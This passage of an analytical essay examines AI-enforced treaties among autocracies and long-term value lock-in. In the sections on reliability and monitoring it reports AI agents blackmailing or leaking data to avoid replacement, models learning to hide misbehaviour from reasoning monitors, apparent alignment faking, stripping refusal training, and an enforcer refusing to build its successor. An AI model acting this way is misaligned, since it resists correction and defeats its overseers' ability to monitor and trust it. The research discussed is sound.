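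In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) describe how an AI agent could handle such questions. Before acting, it would find the relevant clause, list the plausible readings, and consult other legal sources if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance that its action would break the treaty, and refuse to act if that chance exceeded an agreed limit. For hard cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original system, giving each a different summary of the facts, and comparing their answers.

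AI systems already write competent legal arguments. In an experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition in 2025. The scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In other tests, models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. Current models are probably better at both tasks.

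An AI that is better at legal reasoning can also find better loopholes. An agent loyal to its own government might argue that the treaty does not bind it, because it is neither a signatory nor an official. It might also assume unlikely facts that favour its side. If China's agent and Russia's agent read the same clause differently, each ruler could say that his own system had approved what he did. A single AI judge shared by all the members would avoid this, but they would have to agree on who builds it.

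### A system that sticks to the terms

The system must also follow the treaty when it could do otherwise. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is easier than the general problem of making AI safe. An enforcer need not be much more capable than people, and its owners can use slow, expensive checks. They can also reset it often and take a majority vote among several systems. If three systems each made mistakes independently 5 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. But copies of the same model tend to share flaws, so the real improvement would be smaller.

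Today's models are not reliable enough to enforce promises between rulers. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to. The tests did not involve treaty enforcement, but an enforcer would also have to accept replacement and changes to the treaty's terms. Even an enforcer that went wrong in only 1 per cent of its decisions, and made 20 important ones a year, would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten years.

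Monitoring may not catch such failures. Inspectors could read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning does not always show how the model reached its decision. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, training that penalised models for openly considering misbehaviour taught them to hide those thoughts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour to serve long-run goals. An enforcer that did this might protect its mistaken reading of a treaty from correction.

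An imperfect AI enforcer could still be more reliable than rulers, since states have violated about a third of their alliances when war has tested them. But a faulty enforcer might start a war, whereas a ruler who breaks his promise usually stays out of one.

### Proof for a suspicious partner

Two governments can easily check that they hold the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. A matching fingerprint does not show how the model will behave, whether its builder has hidden an instruction in it, or whether the partner's army is actually using it. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A partner would therefore need continuing proof that nobody had altered the model.

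It is even harder to prove that a country has no other powerful systems. China's declared forces could follow a treaty while a secret data centre ran a model that violated it. Ruling this out might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

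Inspectors who look closely enough to be sure a state is keeping its promise may also learn military secrets or how to build better AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) examine ways to prevent this, including secure enclosures whose hardware and code both sides check, and confidential computing, which hides data from a computer's operator while the computer works on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that could confirm a state was following a rule without revealing everything else the chips were doing. The mechanism could also enforce the rule automatically. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology might take several years to develop.

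### The power to punish, and protection from tampering

An enforcer has to be able to punish a breach once it finds one. If it had an army stronger than any member's, it could punish all of them, but it would also be the most powerful force in the coalition. A less drastic option is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that a state loses if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest discuss this as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, but authoritarian allies could use it too.

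Suppose that breaking a promise to send troops would save a ruler 8. If the enforcer always detects a breach, a deposit slightly above 8 is enough to make him keep his word. If it can prove only half of all breaches, the deposit has to be above 16. The larger deposit makes false alarms a serious problem. If the enforcer had a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly seizing a deposit of 16, the ruler would lose about 2.9 on average over ten years, which is more than the 2 he gains from the whole bargain.

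Fast growth would also make a fixed deposit less of a deterrent. A deposit worth 1 per cent of a country's economy would be worth only 0.07 per cent after ten years of 30 per cent annual growth. The members could keep increasing it, but they would also have to decide when to return it, because a patient ruler could wait until then to break the agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could instead keep AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. China could, for example, house some of its chips in Russia.

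Later rulers may try to change the enforcer. Storing copies in several countries would make this harder to do secretly, but would protect less against enemies outside the coalition. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI-run institution could last for millions of years, but they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers support it. A coalition led by China would face an American rival with far more computing power and good reason to attack its enforcer.

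The AI system enforcing the promise would also become outdated, and its replacement would have to enforce the same terms. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that would not do so. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and dangerous, because the ability to change an AI system's goals is an important protection against accidents.

Some changes would be legitimate, since allies often renegotiate their obligations. An enforcer could allow amendments that every member approved, but a strong member might then install a friendly ruler in a neighboring member state and have him approve whatever it wanted.

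### Devices that need less

Governments could use simpler tools without building a complete enforcer.

| Device | What it could do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of weapons | Show what a member has built or moved | In use, through satellites and nuclear inspections |
| Monitoring of data centres | Show whether a member is running forbidden AI | Mostly proposed |
| Jointly held keys | Stop one member from using a weapon or model alone | Used for some weapons and for data, proposed for AI treaties |
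| Chips held abroad | Give a partner something to seize | Proposed as a guarantee |
| Automatic payments | Transfer a deposit after a reported breach | Used in digital finance, proposed for treaties |
| Rule-enforcing chips | Block forbidden uses of AI | Proposed |
| Treaty-following agents | Refuse orders that break a treaty | Proposed, though developers already train models to follow written rules |

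The most detailed plans are for monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty and describes ways to find existing AI chips and bring them under supervision. A talk about such a treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. It considers penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

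Monitoring alone may not make an agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider two blocs that agree not to race for more powerful AI. Both would be safer if they cooperated, but the first to defect would gain a lead. If each believed that the other could break out suddenly, inspections might reveal a breach only after one bloc had already fallen behind. Chips that blocked forbidden work would reduce that danger.

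Jointly held keys have a precedent in nuclear weapons. To launch the Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1958, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key. Today's electronic locks on nuclear weapons, by contrast, stop individuals from using a weapon without authorisation but do not restrain the military as a whole, as Patell and Guest note.

Automatic penalties already exist in digital finance. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis and colleagues) describes cryptographic systems that people have used to coordinate trading programs and other algorithmic agents with a lot of money at stake. A similar program could pay a ruler's deposit to an ally if the ruler broke a promise to send troops. But the program cannot detect whether the troops have arrived, so somebody has to report it, and a ruler could bribe or threaten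 that person.

Few of these devices would do much about the most common complaint in authoritarian coalitions, that an ally did nothing. An air force that refused every illegal order would not have made Russia send it to save Assad in 2024. A second key, which stops a partner from acting alone, can't make him help. To enforce a promise of help, the members would need a large enough penalty for doing nothing, or forces that an AI system could send without asking the ruler.

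A patron might station such forces in its client's country in advance, but the client would worry that they could also remove him. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that let them fire only in response to aggression. Those limits might reassure the client if the threat were a foreign missile. They would be much harder to write for an uprising, because the weapons would have to distinguish a revolution from a large protest.

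### Rulers who want to stay in charge

Autocracies would find several of these requirements harder to meet than democracies would. Their rulers tend to keep military and security matters secret, and few independent journalists or opposition politicians are there to expose a hidden data centre. Partners would therefore rely more on technical checks and on inspections, which a host government can end. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009.

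Many rulers would also refuse to build a machine they could not override. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much of its sovereignty. A personalist ruler has even more to lose, because a force that could punish him for breaking a treaty might also be able to remove him. If his partners suspected that he had kept a secret override, they would have little reason to trust the system. A ruling party might be more willing, since it could hold one of the keys and use the treaty to restrain its own leader.

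In a coalition with Russia, Iran and North Korea, China would be the obvious member to build an AI system to enforce promises, because it has nearly all the group's computing power. Its partners would have to trust a Chinese system with their armies or their money. They could ask for an open model and inspect it, but a hidden instruction might be very hard to find. China's draft export rules would ban sales of its high-performance defence agents, so Beijing would also have to make an exception.

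China might still accept real limits on itself if it badly wanted its partners to believe its promises. In the earlier bargaining example, a binding promise of future payments was enough to keep the partner. The leader has a reason to make such a promise while its partner can still leave, but much less reason once the partner depends on it completely. The coalition would need trustworthy enforcement before AI made the leader dominant, which may not happen because the same progress in AI could bring both at the same time.

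Autocracies have one advantage in making such agreements because fewer people can stop them from signing. A ruler with a compliant legislature and courts could hand part of his army to a joint system in weeks, while an American president would probably face years of argument in Congress. But the same ruler could order his engineers to disconnect the system just as quickly, so easy signing helps only if he can no longer disconnect it once he has signed.

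Autocracies also need such a device more than democracies do. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make its promises more believable by strengthening congressional control over war and oversight of secret weapons programmes. These measures rely on institutions that can embarrass or obstruct a president. A personalist ruler has no real equivalent, so the device might add more to his credibility than to an American president's, if he were willing to accept it.

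### Promises to the other side

Democracies could use all of these tools too, to strengthen their own alliances, and might find it easier than autocracies would to let each other's inspectors in. An American security guarantee that the next president could not withdraw would be worth much more to a country deciding whether to leave China's side.

Enforceable agreements between the two camps could weaken an authoritarian coalition even more directly. If the United States could prove that it would never use AI to overthrow the Chinese or Russian government, those governments would have less reason to stay together for protection. China could also make an enforceable deal with the United States to stop supplying missile parts to Iran. Iran can now hope that China would break such a promise when it was convenient, but it would have no reason to hope for this if the deal were reliably enforced.

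## Could a lasting authoritarian coalition fix its values for the long term?

An AI system that could hold rulers to a treaty could also hold a society to a set of values long after the people who chose them had died. This is one of the main reasons some writers expect advanced AI to make this kind of lock-in possible. A coalition of autocracies would struggle to choose those values together, because its members agree on little except that they should stay in power. The coalition could still lead to lock-in by protecting each regime at home, or by falling under the control of its strongest member.

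### Why values might stop changing

Rulers have always had trouble controlling the future because they die and their successors want different things. MacAskill's essay for Forethought argues that AI could remove this limit. A constitution can survive for centuries because people can copy its text exactly, but they cannot copy the judges who interpret it. A regime with advanced AI could copy the interpreter too, by training a system to understand and enforce its rules. It could then store the original system and use it to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

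The same method could keep a ruler's agents loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Each new copy would start with the original's loyalties, whereas human officials grow old, lose faith or form factions. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No successor like Khrushchev would then have changed course, although the copies might not have cooperated with one another.

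Eventually a regime might need very little force. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people may one day choose their children's preferences too. If a government knew for certain that its citizens would never rebel, it would not need to spy on them.

Writers who make this case assume different things about outside rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's major powers support the institution that keeps the values fixed. MacAskill starts with one dominant country or coalition, but thinks a single country could also fix its values at home for as long as it kept its share of world power. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing long before today's AI, treats free countries outside as the main obstacle.

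### How rivals wear down a closed regime

Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life and remake how people think. Most autocracies are milder. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and both ruled until they died. Their systems softened under successors, such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping, who no longer wanted to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth.

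Caplan thinks this happened mainly because leaders could compare their countries with others. Senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people in free countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the difference by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, so it falls behind and may become weak enough for other countries to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no other countries to envy or keep up with. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the totalitarianism of the twentieth century.

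AI could ease the dilemma for a smaller bloc. A country whose AI systems did most of its research would need fewer foreign ideas, so if those systems were good enough, it could isolate itself without falling behind. AI might also find disloyalty that cameras miss. Caplan expected better surveillance to add little because he thought the main danger was secret sceptics inside the party, and he suggested that brain scans or genetic screening might expose them. An AI system that read every official's messages for years would do the same thing more crudely.

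But the argument applies much better to some autocracies than to others. Caplan notes in a footnote that ordinary authoritarian regimes face only a weak form of this dilemma, since many provide reasonable prosperity and can safely let their people deal with foreigners. China and the Gulf monarchies have traded with democracies for decades, and sent them large numbers of students, without losing control. The disappearance of free countries would probably help North Korea's regime more than theirs.

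### What a coalition would add

A coalition could give its members some of the advantages of a world without free countries. A large bloc could trade, share research and defend itself while limiting contact with everyone else, which Albania could not do alone. If the bloc became stronger than all its rivals combined, it could also stop them from interfering.

The coalition's members could still compare themselves with one another. Caplan warns that the more independent countries there are, the greater the risk that one will liberalise and make the rest look bad. In September 1989, when Hungary and East Germany were both still in the Warsaw Pact, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left for the West within weeks.

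The members would also have to decide which values to fix. China's Communist Party is officially atheist and bases its right to rule on Marxism. Iran's clerics base theirs on Shia Islam, the Saudi king calls himself the custodian of the mosques of Mecca and Medina, and Putin appeals to Russian nationalism and the Orthodox Church. No single constitution could satisfy all of them. But all of these rulers want to stay in power, so they could agree on rules that protect whoever holds office, regardless of belief. For example, they could agree that outsiders should never help to remove a government, and that no member should shelter another's exiles.

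The rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia tried something similar in 1815, when they formed the Holy Alliance in the name of Christian brotherhood. They belonged to the Orthodox, Catholic and Protestant churches, but they all feared revolution. Their shared interest in survival led the tsar to send a large army in 1849 to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary, but it did not hold the coalition together. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria sided diplomatically with Russia's enemies and made Russia withdraw from lands that are now part of Romania. The three dynasties kept their thrones for another sixty years or so, but they went to war on opposite sides in 1914 and had all fallen by the end of 1918.

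However, lock-in does not require rulers to agree about what is good. MacAskill thinks a group might at first secure only its hold on power, and start to fix particular laws later. An agreement that kept each ruler in office would stop the public in every member state from changing its government's values, even if the coalition had no values of its own.

### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | What becomes fixed | What it requires | Main weakness |
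|---|---|---|---|
| The members agree on shared values | One set of rules for the whole bloc | A common ideology or a detailed compromise, and AI to enforce it | The members want different things |
| Each regime fixes its own values, and they guarantee one another | Several different systems, all authoritarian | Non-interference, and probably weapons that favour defence | Quarrels, power shifts, or a member that liberalises |
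| One member absorbs the rest | The leader's values | A very large lead in wealth or weapons | Partners and rivals resist before the lead is decisive |

Fixing a shared set of values looks like the least likely outcome. China and Iran, for example, would have to agree permanently on how far religion may shape the law, and then trust an enforcement system that nobody can yet build. Neither has much reason to try, since each can tolerate the other's beliefs as long as the other remains a useful partner.

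Mutual guarantees suit these rulers much better, because each would decide for his own country. MacAskill suggests that technology might one day make defence so much easier than attack that even fairly weak states could hold their territory indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future in a similar way, with a regime entrenching itself in one of the world's most powerful countries without conquering the others. A coalition might then matter only for a few decades, while its members were still vulnerable. If each became impossible to overthrow, their values would stay fixed even if the coalition dissolved.

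In the third outcome, the leading state outgrows its partners or gains control of the AI they depend on, and the alliance becomes a single state in practice. Disagreement among the members would no longer matter, because one ruler or party would choose for everyone. The coalition would not have lasted in the ordinary sense, but it might have given the leading state the bases, minerals and time it needed. This outcome is the most worrying for lock-in because it removes centres of power that could later have chosen differently. It is also the outcome the weaker members have most reason to prevent.

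### What a thousand years requires

If a coalition has the same risk of ending every year, r, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is (1 − r)^1,000. For that chance to be 50 per cent, the yearly risk must be about 0.07 per cent.

| Yearly risk of ending | Historical comparison | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Close to the rate implied by past alliances that ended, which lasted just over nine years on average | 3 in 100,000 | Practically zero |
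| 2% | Monarchies, as regimes | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | Alliances of all kinds since 1950 | 37% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | None | 93% | 50% |

Alliances since 1950 have been unusually stable, but they still ended at about 14 times the rate that would give a coalition an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. If a coalition needs all its member regimes to survive, each must be more stable still. With four members and independent risks, each regime's yearly risk of falling could be only about 0.017 per cent, or about once in 5,800 years.

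However, a constant risk is a simplification, and AI might make the risk fall over time. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then uses those years to prepare for the next 40. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the last, and a coalition has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each one. Its yearly risk is then about 1 per cent in the first decade and halves with each new stage. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 50 per cent, compared with roughly 4 in 100,000 if the yearly risk had stayed at 1 per cent. If the chance of failing in each stage also halved from one stage to the next, the coalition would have about an 81 per cent chance of never ending.

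A single regime could fix its values for the long term if it kept replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI while its opponents grew weaker. A coalition of equals seems less likely to manage this. Bennett found that alliances seemed to become more likely to dissolve as they aged, and regimes that feel safer at home may need their allies less.

The yearly risk is also uncertain, and this greatly changes the answer. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI leaves a coalition's yearly risk at 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent. The coalition's chance of lasting a millennium is then about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which AI cuts the risk. Using the average risk of about 0.9 per cent would wrongly put that chance at roughly 1 in 10,000. A forecast over a thousand years therefore depends mainly on whether lock-in is feasible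 at all, and the history of alliances provides little evidence about that.

### New inventions, changed minds and disloyal machines

Nobody in 1026 could have planned for railways, nuclear weapons or the internet, and critics can argue that rulers today are no better at foreseeing the next thousand years. MacAskill answers that an unpredictable process can still settle, as the ball does on a roulette wheel. Civilisation may eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover, after which new technology would no longer destabilise governments. Advanced AI would also make rulers better at predicting trouble.

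That answer is more convincing about the distant future than about the next few decades. A coalition would first have to survive a period in which a century of inventions might arrive in ten years, and its members' relative power might change just as fast. Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

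The people at the top may also change their minds. Deng was a veteran of the Chinese revolution and Gorbachev had spent his career in the Soviet party, so both might well have passed loyalty tests based on their records. AI agents whose values never drift would not prevent such a change of mind from taking effect if they obeyed whoever was in charge. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect and give up power, but thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue with the dictator. He adds that people may eventually be able to make a belief unshakeable by altering their own minds. A ruler could do that to himself, or make it a condition of high office.

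New knowledge could make it harder for a coalition to fix its values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will uncover truths that might disrupt society as much as the theory of evolution did. A regime that had already fixed its doctrine would have to suppress such a discovery or let its AI reinterpret the doctrine, and either could go wrong. In a coalition, each ruling group would face this problem. If each of four groups had an independent 10 per cent chance of abandoning its original aims in a given century, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34 per cent.

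Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a more basic problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A ruler who put AI systems in control of his army and police to protect his values would also give them the means to overthrow him. MacAskill thinks an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after such a takeover. Values other than the coalition's might then become fixed for a very long time.

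### Democracies with AI of their own

A coalition led by China would have to fix its values while the United States had far more computing power. Democracies could shelter its exiles, lure away its members or overtake it completely. 80,000 Hours thinks a dictator who tried to entrench himself permanently would probably fail, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

Other countries would have strong reason to fight a coalition that was trying to conquer them, but less reason to risk a nuclear war over one that stayed within its borders. Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany and would probably have remained dictator for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Other countries have lived with the Kim family's rule in North Korea since 1948. So several regimes that guarantee each other's security would be more likely to survive than an expanding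 empire, even though the empire would have more resources.

AI could also weaken the effect of comparisons with life abroad, which Caplan thinks wore down totalitarian elites. If AI made every country rich, officials in a closed regime would have less reason to envy foreigners' wealth. They might still envy foreigners' freedom, but senior officials already have more freedom than the public.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives reasons why one country might never get far ahead. Rapid progress could stall and let others catch up, or many companies might build equally powerful systems. If so, democracies would probably remain strong enough to resist an authoritarian bloc. The bloc's weaker members would also find it easier to avoid being absorbed by its leader.

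### Would several blocs be better than one world order?

Some people might accept several lasting blocs, including authoritarian ones, to avoid a single world order. Caplan's general argument for keeping governments separate is that rival governments have to treat people reasonably well to keep them and their money, and that people can see which policies work when countries try different ones. He argued on the blog Econlib (2008) that those who want a world government to deal with global dangers could be preparing the way for a worse danger.

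The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system. Caplan replied that such a government could itself turn totalitarian, and that no free country would then remain outside it. His objection applies to any world order, even one founded with good intentions, but it does not show that every arrangement of separate states is safe.

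Several permanently authoritarian blocs would preserve more ways of life than one would, since the Chinese, Iranian and Saudi systems differ in religion, law and language. But none would let its public choose a different government, so they would all rule out many of the same futures. Rivalry might also help keep each regime in power, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three warring states "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". If defence were much easier than attack, even a badly run bloc would not have to fear conquest, and it could close its borders to keep people from leaving. Separate blocs would protect much better against values being fixed permanently if at least one bloc were free and people elsewhere could learn about it or move there.

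### Published estimates

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Stable totalitarianism arises in roughly the next century | Below 1% |
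| | A dictator entrenches his rule permanently, if this is possible and he tries | 5% |

Caplan's figures differ by a factor of 250 depending on whether separate countries survive. He also thought it mattered who controlled new technology. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3 per cent if parents could use it freely, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

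The two overall estimates are closer than they look, since 5 per cent over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century, but they rest on different expectations. Caplan thought world government would probably emerge gradually over a few centuries, and doubted that the first country to make an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the rest. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could give a single state that kind of lead much sooner. Both call their estimates very uncertain.

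MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate also covers good outcomes, such as AI-enforced institutions based on liberal values, so it is not a forecast of authoritarian lock-in.

None of these figures is for a coalition. Caplan's 25 per cent would apply if one member absorbed the others and then the rest of the world. His estimates would not cover several regimes each fixing their values at home, because there would be no world government. Today's authoritarian rulers would probably find that outcome the easiest to accept.
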